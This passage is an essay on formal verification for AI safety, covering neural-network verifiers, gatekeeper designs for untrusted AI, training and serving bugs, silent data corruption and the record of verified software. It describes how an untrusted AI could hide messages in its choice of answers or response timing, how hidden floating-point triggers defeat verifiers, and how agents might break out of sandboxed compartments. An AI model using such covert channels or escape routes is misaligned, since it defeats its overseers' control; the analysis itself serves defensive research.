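The network switches off the alarm and raises the pressure. The compiler, kernel and processor all worked correctly, and the theorem is true. But the theorem holds for every possible W, including weights that would have chosen the first plan, so it gives no evidence about which kind of weights the plant has.

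Verifying the training program wouldn't help either. Engineers could prove that it correctly adjusts the weights to raise the score, and it would still produce a network that turns off alarms. Even with the right score, training only selects weights that do well on the training examples, so the network might behave differently in situations those examples didn't cover.

The owners need a theorem about this particular W, for example that no input x makes the network switch off the alarm. Anyone can see the problem in the table from two numbers, but a real network has no weight labelled "alarm", and Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". He notes that even a very small model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

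### What people have proved about trained networks

Researchers can prove some things about much smaller networks. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. One property is that the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to verify a full set of such properties with the company's software.

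These are useful theorems about what the weights compute, and verifying the inference program can't provide them. But they don't prove that two aircraft will never collide, because that also depends on the pilots, the sensors and how the aircraft respond.

To see why size matters, suppose a network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that both equal x. Its output is the first unit minus the second, which is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit can bound the output only between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x into 100 pieces and treating each separately narrows the bound to ±0.01. Doing the same for all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network would produce ten billion pieces, and a photograph has many thousands of inputs.

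Better verifiers keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs, which gives the exact answer 0 here without splitting. They split the problem only where their bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won the 2025 round of an annual contest for such tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, each with at most six hours of computing time. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

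Many of the problems concern *local robustness*. Given a picture x and a small number ε, the tool has to prove that the network gives the same label to every picture whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. This specification is precise, but it covers only pictures very close to x. Proving that the network recognizes every picture of a cat would require a formal definition of a picture of a cat, so the specification gap exists even for this simple task.

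One of the largest networks in the 2025 problems was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. A language model with three billion weights, which is small by current standards, is more than 20 times as large. NNV, one of the competing tools, also offers a statistical method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

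Other researchers verify a small network together with the machine it controls. A friendly competition in 2026 tested four tools on 12 such problems. The theorems can cover properties closer to what people care about, such as whether a simulated vehicle stays out of a forbidden area, but the networks are far smaller than a language model.

Compact proofs use an explanation of how a network works to shorten proofs about its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn the explanation into a program that takes the weights and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a tighter bound, a quicker proof, or both.

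In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this on small networks, similar to language models, that had learned to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. Running the network on all of them would prove its accuracy. But if the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it, a proof can rely mainly on comparing pairs of numbers, of which there are only 4,096.

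They found that understanding the model shortened the proofs, but they also ran into a problem they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way. If 100 unexplained parts each contribute an error of up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total error of 1, even though the total would typically be about 0.1 if the signs were random. In a deeper network, these allowances can grow from layer to layer until the bound is useless. The paper suggests arguing about typical cases instead, but the result would no longer be a worst-case guarantee.

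Gross and colleagues' networks had a single layer and lacked components that almost all practical language models have. So the argument from learned models is well supported as a description of what people can do now. No published proof comes close to showing that a frontier model has good intentions, and it isn't clear what exactly such a proof would establish.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

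Some critics claim that verifying an AI is impossible in principle, citing a theorem that the logician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns a program's behavior rather than its code, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose that a procedure D could always determine whether a program will ever open a certain valve. Someone could then write a program Q that runs D on Q's own code, opens the valve if D's output is "never", and otherwise halts without opening it. D is wrong about Q in both cases, so no such procedure exists.

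This theorem is about deciding *every* program, so people can still prove properties of particular programs, as the seL4 developers did, and stick to designs they understand, as Yudkowsky argued about chips.

Programmers can put a program they don't understand inside one they do. Suppose a program A requests pressures, and a second program passes on each request p if p ≤ 100 and passes on 100 otherwise. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every such A, whether it ever requests more than 100. But the second program never passes on more than 100, whatever A is, and the proof takes two lines.

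Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a network that reads an input of fixed size and performs a fixed number of operations, because someone could in principle test every input. Verifying such a network can still take an impractical amount of computation. Each hidden unit of an ACAS Xu network is either on or off, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifying networks of this type is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This limit concerns the worst case, and verifiers solve many ACAS Xu problems anyway. Rice's theorem becomes relevant when an AI can run indefinitely with unlimited external memory.

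Omohundro goes too far when he claims that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem, but that covers only statements that follow from the axioms. One counterexample is a program that keeps searching for a contradiction in its own axioms and opens the valve only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve stays shut, but proving this from those axioms would amount to proving their consistency, which Löb's theorem rules out. The example is artificial. For ordinary cases, Omohundro gives good advice, which is that engineers who can't predict how long a search will take should give it a time limit and a safe fallback, and prove that those work.

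### Dickson's five limits

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson accepts that people can prove things about programs, but doubts that proofs will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who later took over ARIA's programme, answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson first claims that proofs apply to symbols, so people can at best prove things about rough approximations of the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to check that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, flawless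 software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

The figures may understate the importance of software for AI, because software on Mars doesn't face an adversary searching for bugs, as an AI's software might. But the same logic applies to an AI if most of the danger comes from its goals.

Ammann replies that a model can be rough and still support a guarantee, as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, the model might establish only that a machine stays below 50 degrees, without specifying its exact temperature. She would also add a monitor that compares the machine with the model and switches to a cautious backup if they don't match.

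Dickson also thinks rough estimates of failure rates would be a reasonable aim, but that advocates want guarantees of zero failures. Agustin Martinez Suñe objects that the Guaranteed Safe AI paper allows specifications to include probabilities of harm. The paper does allow this, but Tegmark and Omohundro's comparison with immutable laws of physics gave Dickson some reason to think the movement wanted zero failures.

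His second claim is that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. To prove a DNA sequence harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because a true statement can mislead people out of context.

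The replies propose easier questions about DNA. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell, by modelling each one against the proteins on the cell's surface. Refusing to make every sequence that fails this test would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro suggests that DNA synthesizers make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved.

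Omohundro's version is much easier to specify because a program can check whether a sequence is on a list without knowing any biology, and the board makes all the difficult judgments. Ammann's test would need very good models of proteins and would still miss some dangers. Dickson gives the example of sequences that don't need a protein to get into a human cell because someone inserts them directly with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Ammann agrees with Dickson about chatbots, since she thinks natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

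The third claim is that prediction requires complete data about the starting conditions. Dickson points out that a multi-year effort involving Google mapped one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion terabytes.

Ammann's answer works here, at least for simple machines. An engineer who knows only that a tank is between 20 and 40 degrees and can't warm by more than one degree a minute can conclude, without a more exact measurement, that it will stay at or below 50 degrees for ten minutes. Many machines have simple bounds like these, though a brain does not.

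Fourth, Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but not with models and specifications until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. He reasons that artificial general intelligence would only match human experts, who have already spent millions of hours on these problems. But 100,000 copies of such an AI could work another ten million hours in about four days. Laboratory experiments would still take time, so his argument is stronger for biology than for software. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of models and find surprising counterexamples, while people keep control of the result.

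Last, Dickson asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the actual machine. The machine may have a back door or a manufacturing defect, and a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it. He concludes that guarantees will require continuous physical inspection. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but admits that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

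This last exchange supports the people who worry about the substrate. If the guarantee depends on which machine is running, someone has to check every layer of that machine. Dickson wants developers to keep improving tools like PropCheck, because AI systems may soon run power plants and water treatment plants. He argues against expecting too much from proofs, but gives no reason to leave software unverified.

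### Proofs from systems that nobody trusts

Omohundro thinks critics have his argument backwards. He still argues, as he did with Tegmark, that powerful AIs will find the weaknesses in systems that nobody has proved safe. He doesn't claim that formal methods can guarantee any property people might want. In his comments, he accepts that the behaviour of large networks is not yet understood, and proposes "precise coarse safety criteria" that a verified gatekeeper can enforce on their actions.

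Ammann also largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that large networks are intractable to verify, but doesn't think this matters much for her approach. The network only has to supply a proof about each action it proposes, as in proof-carrying code, so no proof about the network itself is needed. If the plant's badly trained network proposed a pressure of 120, the proposal would be rejected because the network could not produce a valid proof that 120 ≤ 100.

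Ammann describes an arrangement that makes such limits easier to choose. An advanced controller, here a neural network, runs the machine, and a gatekeeper switches to a simple backup if necessary. Engineers only have to prove that the machine always stays in a state from which the backup can return it to safety. They don't have to define safety in general or understand the network. Suppose an emergency vent can bring a tank back to safety from any pressure up to 110, and the pressure rises by at most 5 in one step. If the gatekeeper switches to the vent at the first reading above 100, the pressure is at most 105 at that point and at most 110 when the vent takes effect.

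The specification still leaves things out. A network that can't raise the pressure might mix the wrong chemicals. Engineers can add a rule about mixtures, but they may not think of every rule, and a capable AI may look for whatever they missed. Omohundro has compared the job to designing bridges, where engineers follow precise rules that could become formal ones. One reader replied that these rules work because engineers want their bridges to stay up, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could design one that obeyed them all. This is a serious problem for narrow specifications, because a gatekeeper is supposed to work without anyone having to trust the AI's intentions.

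An untrusted AI could also hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 plans all meet the specification, picking one can convey 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. A commenter pointed out that the AI might still send information through the time it takes to answer. To close that channel, engineers would have to control how the machine runs the program as well as what the program outputs.

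In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that their plan is feasible, but argue that it is important because today's AI or its near successors need rigorous guarantees. He called the plan vaporware and asked for a demonstration. He thought monitoring for surprises was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

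The last criticism seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. His complaint about feasibility and importance is harder to answer. Ammann names electrical grids and supply chains as good uses, and she expects secure infrastructure to reduce the harm that hostile people and AIs can do. But people will also want AI to write, advise and negotiate, and a gatekeeper with a formal specification offers little protection in those tasks.

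### Not sufficient and not necessary

Together, these arguments make a strong case that a verified substrate is not sufficient for a safe AI, since the plant's network would cause a leak even on a perfect machine. They don't show that a verified substrate is unnecessary, just as crashes caused by bad drivers don't show that cars can do without brakes.

The arguments do affect how much verification is worth at a given time, because the total risk is roughly the sum of the risks from each part. If there is a 10% chance that the specification or the weights are bad, and an independent 0.1% chance of a disastrous fault in the substrate, perfecting the substrate would reduce the total only from about 10.1% to 10%. The substrate would become the larger danger only after better training and specifications had cut the first risk below 0.1%.

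Hoare's observation is one of the few points that bear directly on whether verifying the substrate is necessary. If faults in the lower layers rarely do serious harm, ordinary testing may be good enough. Whether they do depends on how often such faults occur and what effects they have, which neither Rice's theorem nor the difficulty of defining friendliness can settle.

The substrate can matter more when people distrust the learned model. If they could establish that a network's weights were safe, a flaw in the operating system would matter less, because the network would not try to exploit it. When they can't, and rely on a gatekeeper instead, the plant's safety depends on a few hundred lines of checking code and on every layer that runs them.

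## Whether low-level faults have changed what AI systems do

Developers have published accounts of several faults in the code and hardware that train or run their AI systems, and researchers have deliberately introduced others for study. For each fault, it matters which layer failed, whether the system stopped or kept working towards something wrong, and whether a proof would have caught the fault. Yudkowsky was less worried about crashes, which people notice, than about a fault that would leave an AI running with a damaged goal.

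### The reversed sign at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the clearest case of a changed goal. Daniel Ziegler and his colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Hired workers picked the happiest of four possible continuations. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices, and training then pushed the language model towards text that the reward model scored highly.

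A model trained only to maximize reward can learn to produce gibberish that earns a high reward, so the training goal included a penalty for straying from the original model. The model was meant to maximize r − βK, where r is the reward, K is the distance from the original model and β is the weight of the penalty.

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They note that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The following algebra fits their description, if the first reversal applied to the whole formula:

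| Signs reversed | What the training maximizes | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| None | r − βK | Happy and fluent |
| The whole formula | −(r − βK) = −r + βK | Unpleasant and incoherent |
| The whole formula and the penalty | −(r + βK) = −r − βK | Unpleasant and fluent |

According to a formula that Ziegler and his colleagues also give, the intended training would ideally make the probability of each text proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). Suppose that a happy sentence has r/β = 2 and an equally likely offensive one has r/β = −2. Correct training makes the happy sentence e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the offensive one, and reversing r gives the offensive sentence the same advantage. Gibberish stays rare in both cases because the original model hardly ever wrote it.

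The workers were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The developers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They called the result "maximally bad output" and suggested letting any worker who rated the text stop a training run, just as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.

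This fault was in the training program, above the software substrate, so a verified compiler would have preserved the wrong sign. A proof about the training program could have caught it, if the specification required the training to increase r − βK. A test of whether the program rewarded a cheerful sentence more than a nasty one could also have caught it, with much less work.

Training data can also reverse a reward model's preferences without any bug in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that further training a state-of-the-art reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains as well.

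### Three bugs in the servers that run Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the infrastructure that serves its Claude models to users. These faults made the models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The infrastructure is complicated, partly because Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips.

On August 5, the software that distributes requests began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sharply increased the errors, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly.

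On August 25, Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A language model assigns a probability to every next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

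The remaining fault was in XLA, the tensor compiler for TPUs, and it began with rounding. Claude's token probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but XLA converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4008, which a 16-bit number stores as about 0.4004. One part of the program works in 32 bits and computes the highest probability as 0.4008. Another part keeps only tokens whose stored probability is at least that high, so it drops the most likely token.

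Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that the most likely token was sometimes dropped, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. The program used a faster routine that found the most likely tokens only approximately. Its errors should have affected only unlikely tokens, but for some model configurations and some numbers of simultaneous requests it returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and later switched to an exact routine.

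A verified compiler might have prevented only part of this. XLA has an option, on by default, that permits extra precision, so the conversion to 32 bits was expected behaviour and a correctness theorem for XLA would have to permit it. The faulty approximate routine was a real bug, and a proof could have exposed it if the specification required the most likely token to be among the results. Engineers could write a specification for routing requests, but proving a program correct doesn't help much if people then give it the wrong settings.

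None of these faults stopped the servers, and Anthropic describes worse answers rather than any change in Claude's goals. Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks and safety evaluations, didn't reveal the problem. Users complained, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had attributed unauthorized actions by its AI agents during evaluations that year to misconfiguration.

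### Processors that miscalculate without warning

Hardware can also give wrong results without any error signal, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. The usual cause in large data centres is a defect in one device that causes errors only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads. Error-correcting memory can repair many flipped bits in stored data, but it can't detect an error made during a calculation.

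Such defects are rare in any one chip, but large training runs use thousands of chips for months. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that such corruption happened every week or two during Gemini's training.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that a cloud company had kept out of service because of silent data corruption. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. They made the computation deterministic, so healthy machines always produced identical results and any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

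Some of the machines made no errors in one test, while the worst got almost 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. Even so, in any single training step the errors changed the gradient, which the training program uses to adjust the weights, by at most 5.1% of its size.

The researchers then let the errors accumulate while they trained models from scratch. Engineers usually monitor training by the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. The loss looked normal on every faulty machine, but the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. The speed of the drift was similar on most machines, whether errors were frequent or rare. Ma and colleagues concluded that an error mainly acts as a trigger that sends training down a different path.

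The faults usually had little effect on the models' answers. When Mistral 7B was fine-tuned on CosmosQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, most faulty machines produced a model about as accurate as the healthy machine's. These models' answers differed from the healthy model's on at most about 6% of the questions, while shuffling the training examples differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong. The healthy machine's model scored 91%, and Mistral 7B had scored 56% before fine-tuning.

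These results are reassuring about accuracy, since developers already accept the variation that comes from random shuffling. They are less informative about goals, because the experiments measured only loss and correct answers. Anyone who tested the model that scored zero would have noticed that it was useless.

Other researchers inject errors deliberately, which lets them choose where each error occurs, though the errors may not resemble real defects. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped individual bits while a small language model was training. Each number they corrupted had 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the number's size) and seven for the digits. In their first experiment, only errors in the exponent made a measurable difference.

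For example, if an error changes 0.01 to −0.01 in a sum of thousands of similar terms, the total changes by only 0.02. If it flips the highest bit of the exponent instead, 0.01 becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁶, which is far larger than the rest of the sum. Errors like this often produced results that the computer marked as "not a number", which are easy to notice.

This finding is relevant to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that stores the sign of its goal in a single bit. A trained network's behaviour is spread over millions or billions of weights, and no single bit holds the sign of its goal. But the program that trains the network does have a single sign in front of the reward, and OpenAI's bug reversed that sign.

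In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared errors that soon fade with errors that do lasting damage. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time in two small language models, at 1% of the training steps. Many errors introduced while the models were computing predictions caused a large jump in the loss, but later training gradually repaired the damage. Errors in the numbers that determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word barely changed the loss at first, but they left the largest difference at the end. Monitoring only for sudden jumps in the loss would therefore miss the lasting errors. How much this matters isn't settled, because Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors during prediction had little effect on the final loss.

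Proving a processor's design correct would not prevent errors from defective chips. Repeating the calculation is more useful against them. Xia and colleagues run the vulnerable attention calculations twice and compare the results, and elsewhere they use checks that need less computation. On two somewhat larger models, this kept training close to normal and added between 1.65% and 6.76% to its running time.

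### Networks that are robust only in exact arithmetic

A proof about a neural network can fail on a real computer even if the software has no bugs and the chip has no defects. Proofs of local robustness usually treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them.

Consider a computer that stores only three significant digits and has to add 3, 3, 4, 1,000 and −1,000. The true total is 10.

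| Step | Small numbers first | 1,000 first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1,000 + 3 = 1,003, stored as 1,000 |
| 2 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 1,000 + 3 = 1,003, stored as 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 | 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, stored as 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,010 − 1,000 = 10 | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |

Both columns add the same five numbers, and the computer rounds correctly every time. When 1,000 comes first, rounding removes each small number as soon as the computer adds it.

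Suppose a network labels a picture as a stop sign if this total is more than 5. The label then depends on the order of addition. A verifier that adds the small numbers first never needs to round, so it calculates a total of exactly 10, even if it carefully accounts for its own rounding errors. That total is correct in exact arithmetic, but not when the network runs on a computer that starts with 1,000.

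A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and the order in which it adds the numbers can change with the hardware, the software library and how many inputs it processes together.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can defeat proofs about trained networks. They used networks that recognize handwritten digits and small photographs, and a verifier called MIPVerify. Their attack on a picture has three steps:

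1. They darken the picture until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust around it.
2. They use the verifier to find the nearby picture that comes closest to getting a different label.
3. They make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the brightness values of that picture, until rounding errors tip it over to the wrong label.

They tried this on 32 pictures from each of two collections, with five ways of running the network, making 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a picture that the network mislabelled, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such picture. Ordinary use would be very unlikely to produce these pictures, so the result matters most when someone is searching for them.

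An attacker who can also supply the network can do much more. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid triggers in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One trigger adds 512 ones, a large number and the negative of that number. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the large number is 16,777,216, and adding 1 to it changes nothing, so the total is 512 if the large number comes after the ones and 0 if it comes first. A total of 0 makes the network give wrong labels.

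Another of their networks had a trigger that went off more easily. On one GPU, it labelled 98.11% of the digits correctly when it processed ten pictures at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and all of them missed the trigger with 512 ones. That trigger didn't go off in any environment the researchers tried. The verifiers also missed a trigger that did go off, depending on whether the computer used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The researchers call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its conclusions hold for the exact network, and *practically sound* if they hold for the network as it really runs. They knew of no verifier that was practically sound in general.

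In both studies, the compiler, library and processor could all work as intended. The proofs failed because, like the proof in Bentley's textbook, they assumed ideal arithmetic. A verified compiler would help only if people also proved properties of the arithmetic it produces.

Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network to numbers that are multiples of a fixed step. If the rounding error is always less than half a step, the computer can recover the exact answer by rounding to the nearest multiple. With a step of 1, for instance, it would round both 6.8 and 7.3 to 7. Szász and colleagues think a practically sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of addition that the verifier can follow. So people who want proofs about a network's weights have a reason to work on the substrate too, because they need to know exactly what arithmetic it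 will perform.

### Did the harmless failures come first?

Yudkowsky expected about a hundred innocent mistakes for every one that made an AI act unfriendly. OpenAI and Anthropic described four accidental software faults, none of which stopped the system. Three lowered the quality of answers and one reversed the goal. Meta's six hardware errors interrupted its training, but most of the 15 faulty machines kept training without any obvious problem. There is no evidence that any of these hardware errors changed a goal. The rounding failures were all silent, but researchers had caused them deliberately.

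One reversed goal for every three innocent mistakes is much worse than Yudkowsky's ratio, but published cases aren't a random sample. Engineers fix many crashes without writing about them, whereas OpenAI described its bug because the result was so remarkable. This makes changed goals look more common than they are. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it omits faults that nobody has found, and quiet faults are the hardest to find. The cases therefore can't confirm or refute his ratio, but they do show that a simple coding error can reverse a system's goal without making the system less competent.

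That error was above the substrate, and none of these accidents involved a compiler or processor changing a goal. This is some evidence against making the lower layers the first priority, at least for today's trained networks. It is weaker evidence about an AI that searches for faults, since no one was looking for a way to cause these accidents.

Yudkowsky also expected blatant failures of an AI's goals to come before hidden ones. OpenAI's bug fits this prediction, because anyone reading the model's output could tell it wasn't working properly. But people noticed only after training was over, which would be too late if the AI could already do serious harm.

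Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which suggests another problem with waiting for warnings. An AI that recovered even better, as Yudkowsky wanted, would show fewer signs that something underneath it was broken.

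## How well verified software has held up

None of the accidents at AI companies involved verified software, so they can't show how much a proof would have helped. Better evidence comes from people who tried to break verified systems and recorded whether each failure was in the proved part, the specification, the unverified code around it, the proof tools or the hardware.

### Random programs for C compilers

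*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compile it with several compilers and run the results. If one checksum differs from the majority, its compiler probably mistranslated the program.

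The hard part was writing random programs with only one correct output. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets the compiler choose freely in 52 more. If a test program relied on any of these, two correct compilers could produce different outputs.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes tests of 11 compilers that led to more than 325 bug reports to their developers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For instance, a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 to return true.

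CompCert, the verified compiler, also failed, but in different places. Six bugs that produced wrong code were in its front end, which nobody had verified at the time. One made CompCert evaluate −1 as greater than 1, as happens when a machine reads −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the rule that a certain offset must fit in 16 bits. CompCert therefore produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, below the minimum of −32,768. The assembler caught the error, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

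All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stages, which include most optimizations. CompCert's middle stages are verified, and Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs there in about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

This is strong evidence for the parts of C that Csmith uses. But the programs it generated had no recursion, dynamic memory, or floating-point numbers, and floating-point numbers are most of what a neural network computes with.

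Testing alone also removed many bugs. On a million random programs generated by a tool called Csmith, version 2.4 of the LLVM compiler produced wrong code for about 7.5%, and version 2.8 for 0.0002%, or two programs. The second figure makes LLVM look more reliable than it is, because its developers had been fixing the bugs found with Csmith, and other kinds of program may trigger other bugs.

The researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. This supports compiling an AI's safety checks with a second compiler, at least as a defence against accidents.

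### Sixteen bugs in verified servers

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each must keep copies of data consistent across several machines when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement correctly. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and spent more than eight months looking for protocol errors.

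They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols. Mature unverified systems of the same type have many protocol bugs.

Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before the new one was on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. In another case, if a client put a line break inside a request, the server treated the text after it as a second command.

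One of the 11 is harder to classify. When a copy fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof did not cover the function's memory use. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably blame the runtime rather than the verified code, but the crash would have made the server unavailable to users in either case.

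Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools report success for an incorrect program.

The remaining two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that recognizes duplicate requests, and the altered server still passed verification. A bank's server with this flaw could make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and had not set out to prove this property.

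The shim layer, specifications and supporting scripts typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. This makes them a good target for testing, and the team's toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no shim bugs. This suggests that extending proofs into the shim layer prevents bugs there, though IronFleet is only one system.

### Attacks on a helicopter

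Testing and use had found 16 defects in the seL4 kernel's C code before verification began, and the attempt to prove the code correct found another 144.

Professional attackers tested verified software in HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Early in the programme, they easily took control of a small drone running ordinary software. Engineers then rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The formally verified seL4 kernel kept the programs on Little Bird's mission computer in separate compartments.

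In 2015, the attackers had six weeks with the helicopter's systems and full control of one compartment, which ran Linux and the camera software. They never broke out of that compartment or disturbed the rest of the system.

This is the closest real test of what an AI safety design would need from a kernel, since an AI agent behind a verified boundary also starts with control of one compartment. But only a few people looked for a way out, and only for six weeks, whereas AI agents could search for much longer and in great numbers. They could also use kinds of attack that the 2015 team didn't know about, such as Spectre, which became public in January 2018.

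### A proof that reaches machine code

Verdi and Chapar run on the unverified runtime and libraries of the language OCaml, and two of their bugs depended on how these behave. CakeML avoids this dependence because its theorem covers the machine code it produces, including its garbage collector. In 2019, its developers connected the theorem to a proof about a small processor called Silver, so the combined proof covered everything from a source program to a description of the circuit. They still had to trust the tools that turned this description into working hardware, and some code for communicating with the outside world.

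CakeML's theorem lets a compiled program stop early if it runs out of memory, so a crash like Verdi's would not violate it. Researchers have since proved limits on memory use for some CakeML programs. CakeML has had far fewer users and attackers than CompCert or seL4, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of reliability. CakeML mainly shows that people can build the whole chain.

### New bugs, many of them found with AI

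Cryptographic libraries are among the most widely used verified software. One of them, HACL*, supplies code to Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified code, and add about 1,800 lines of unverified C. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), written by one of the library's creators, reviews its nine years of use. The developers twice found errors in the specifications, but most of the bugs were in the unverified C.

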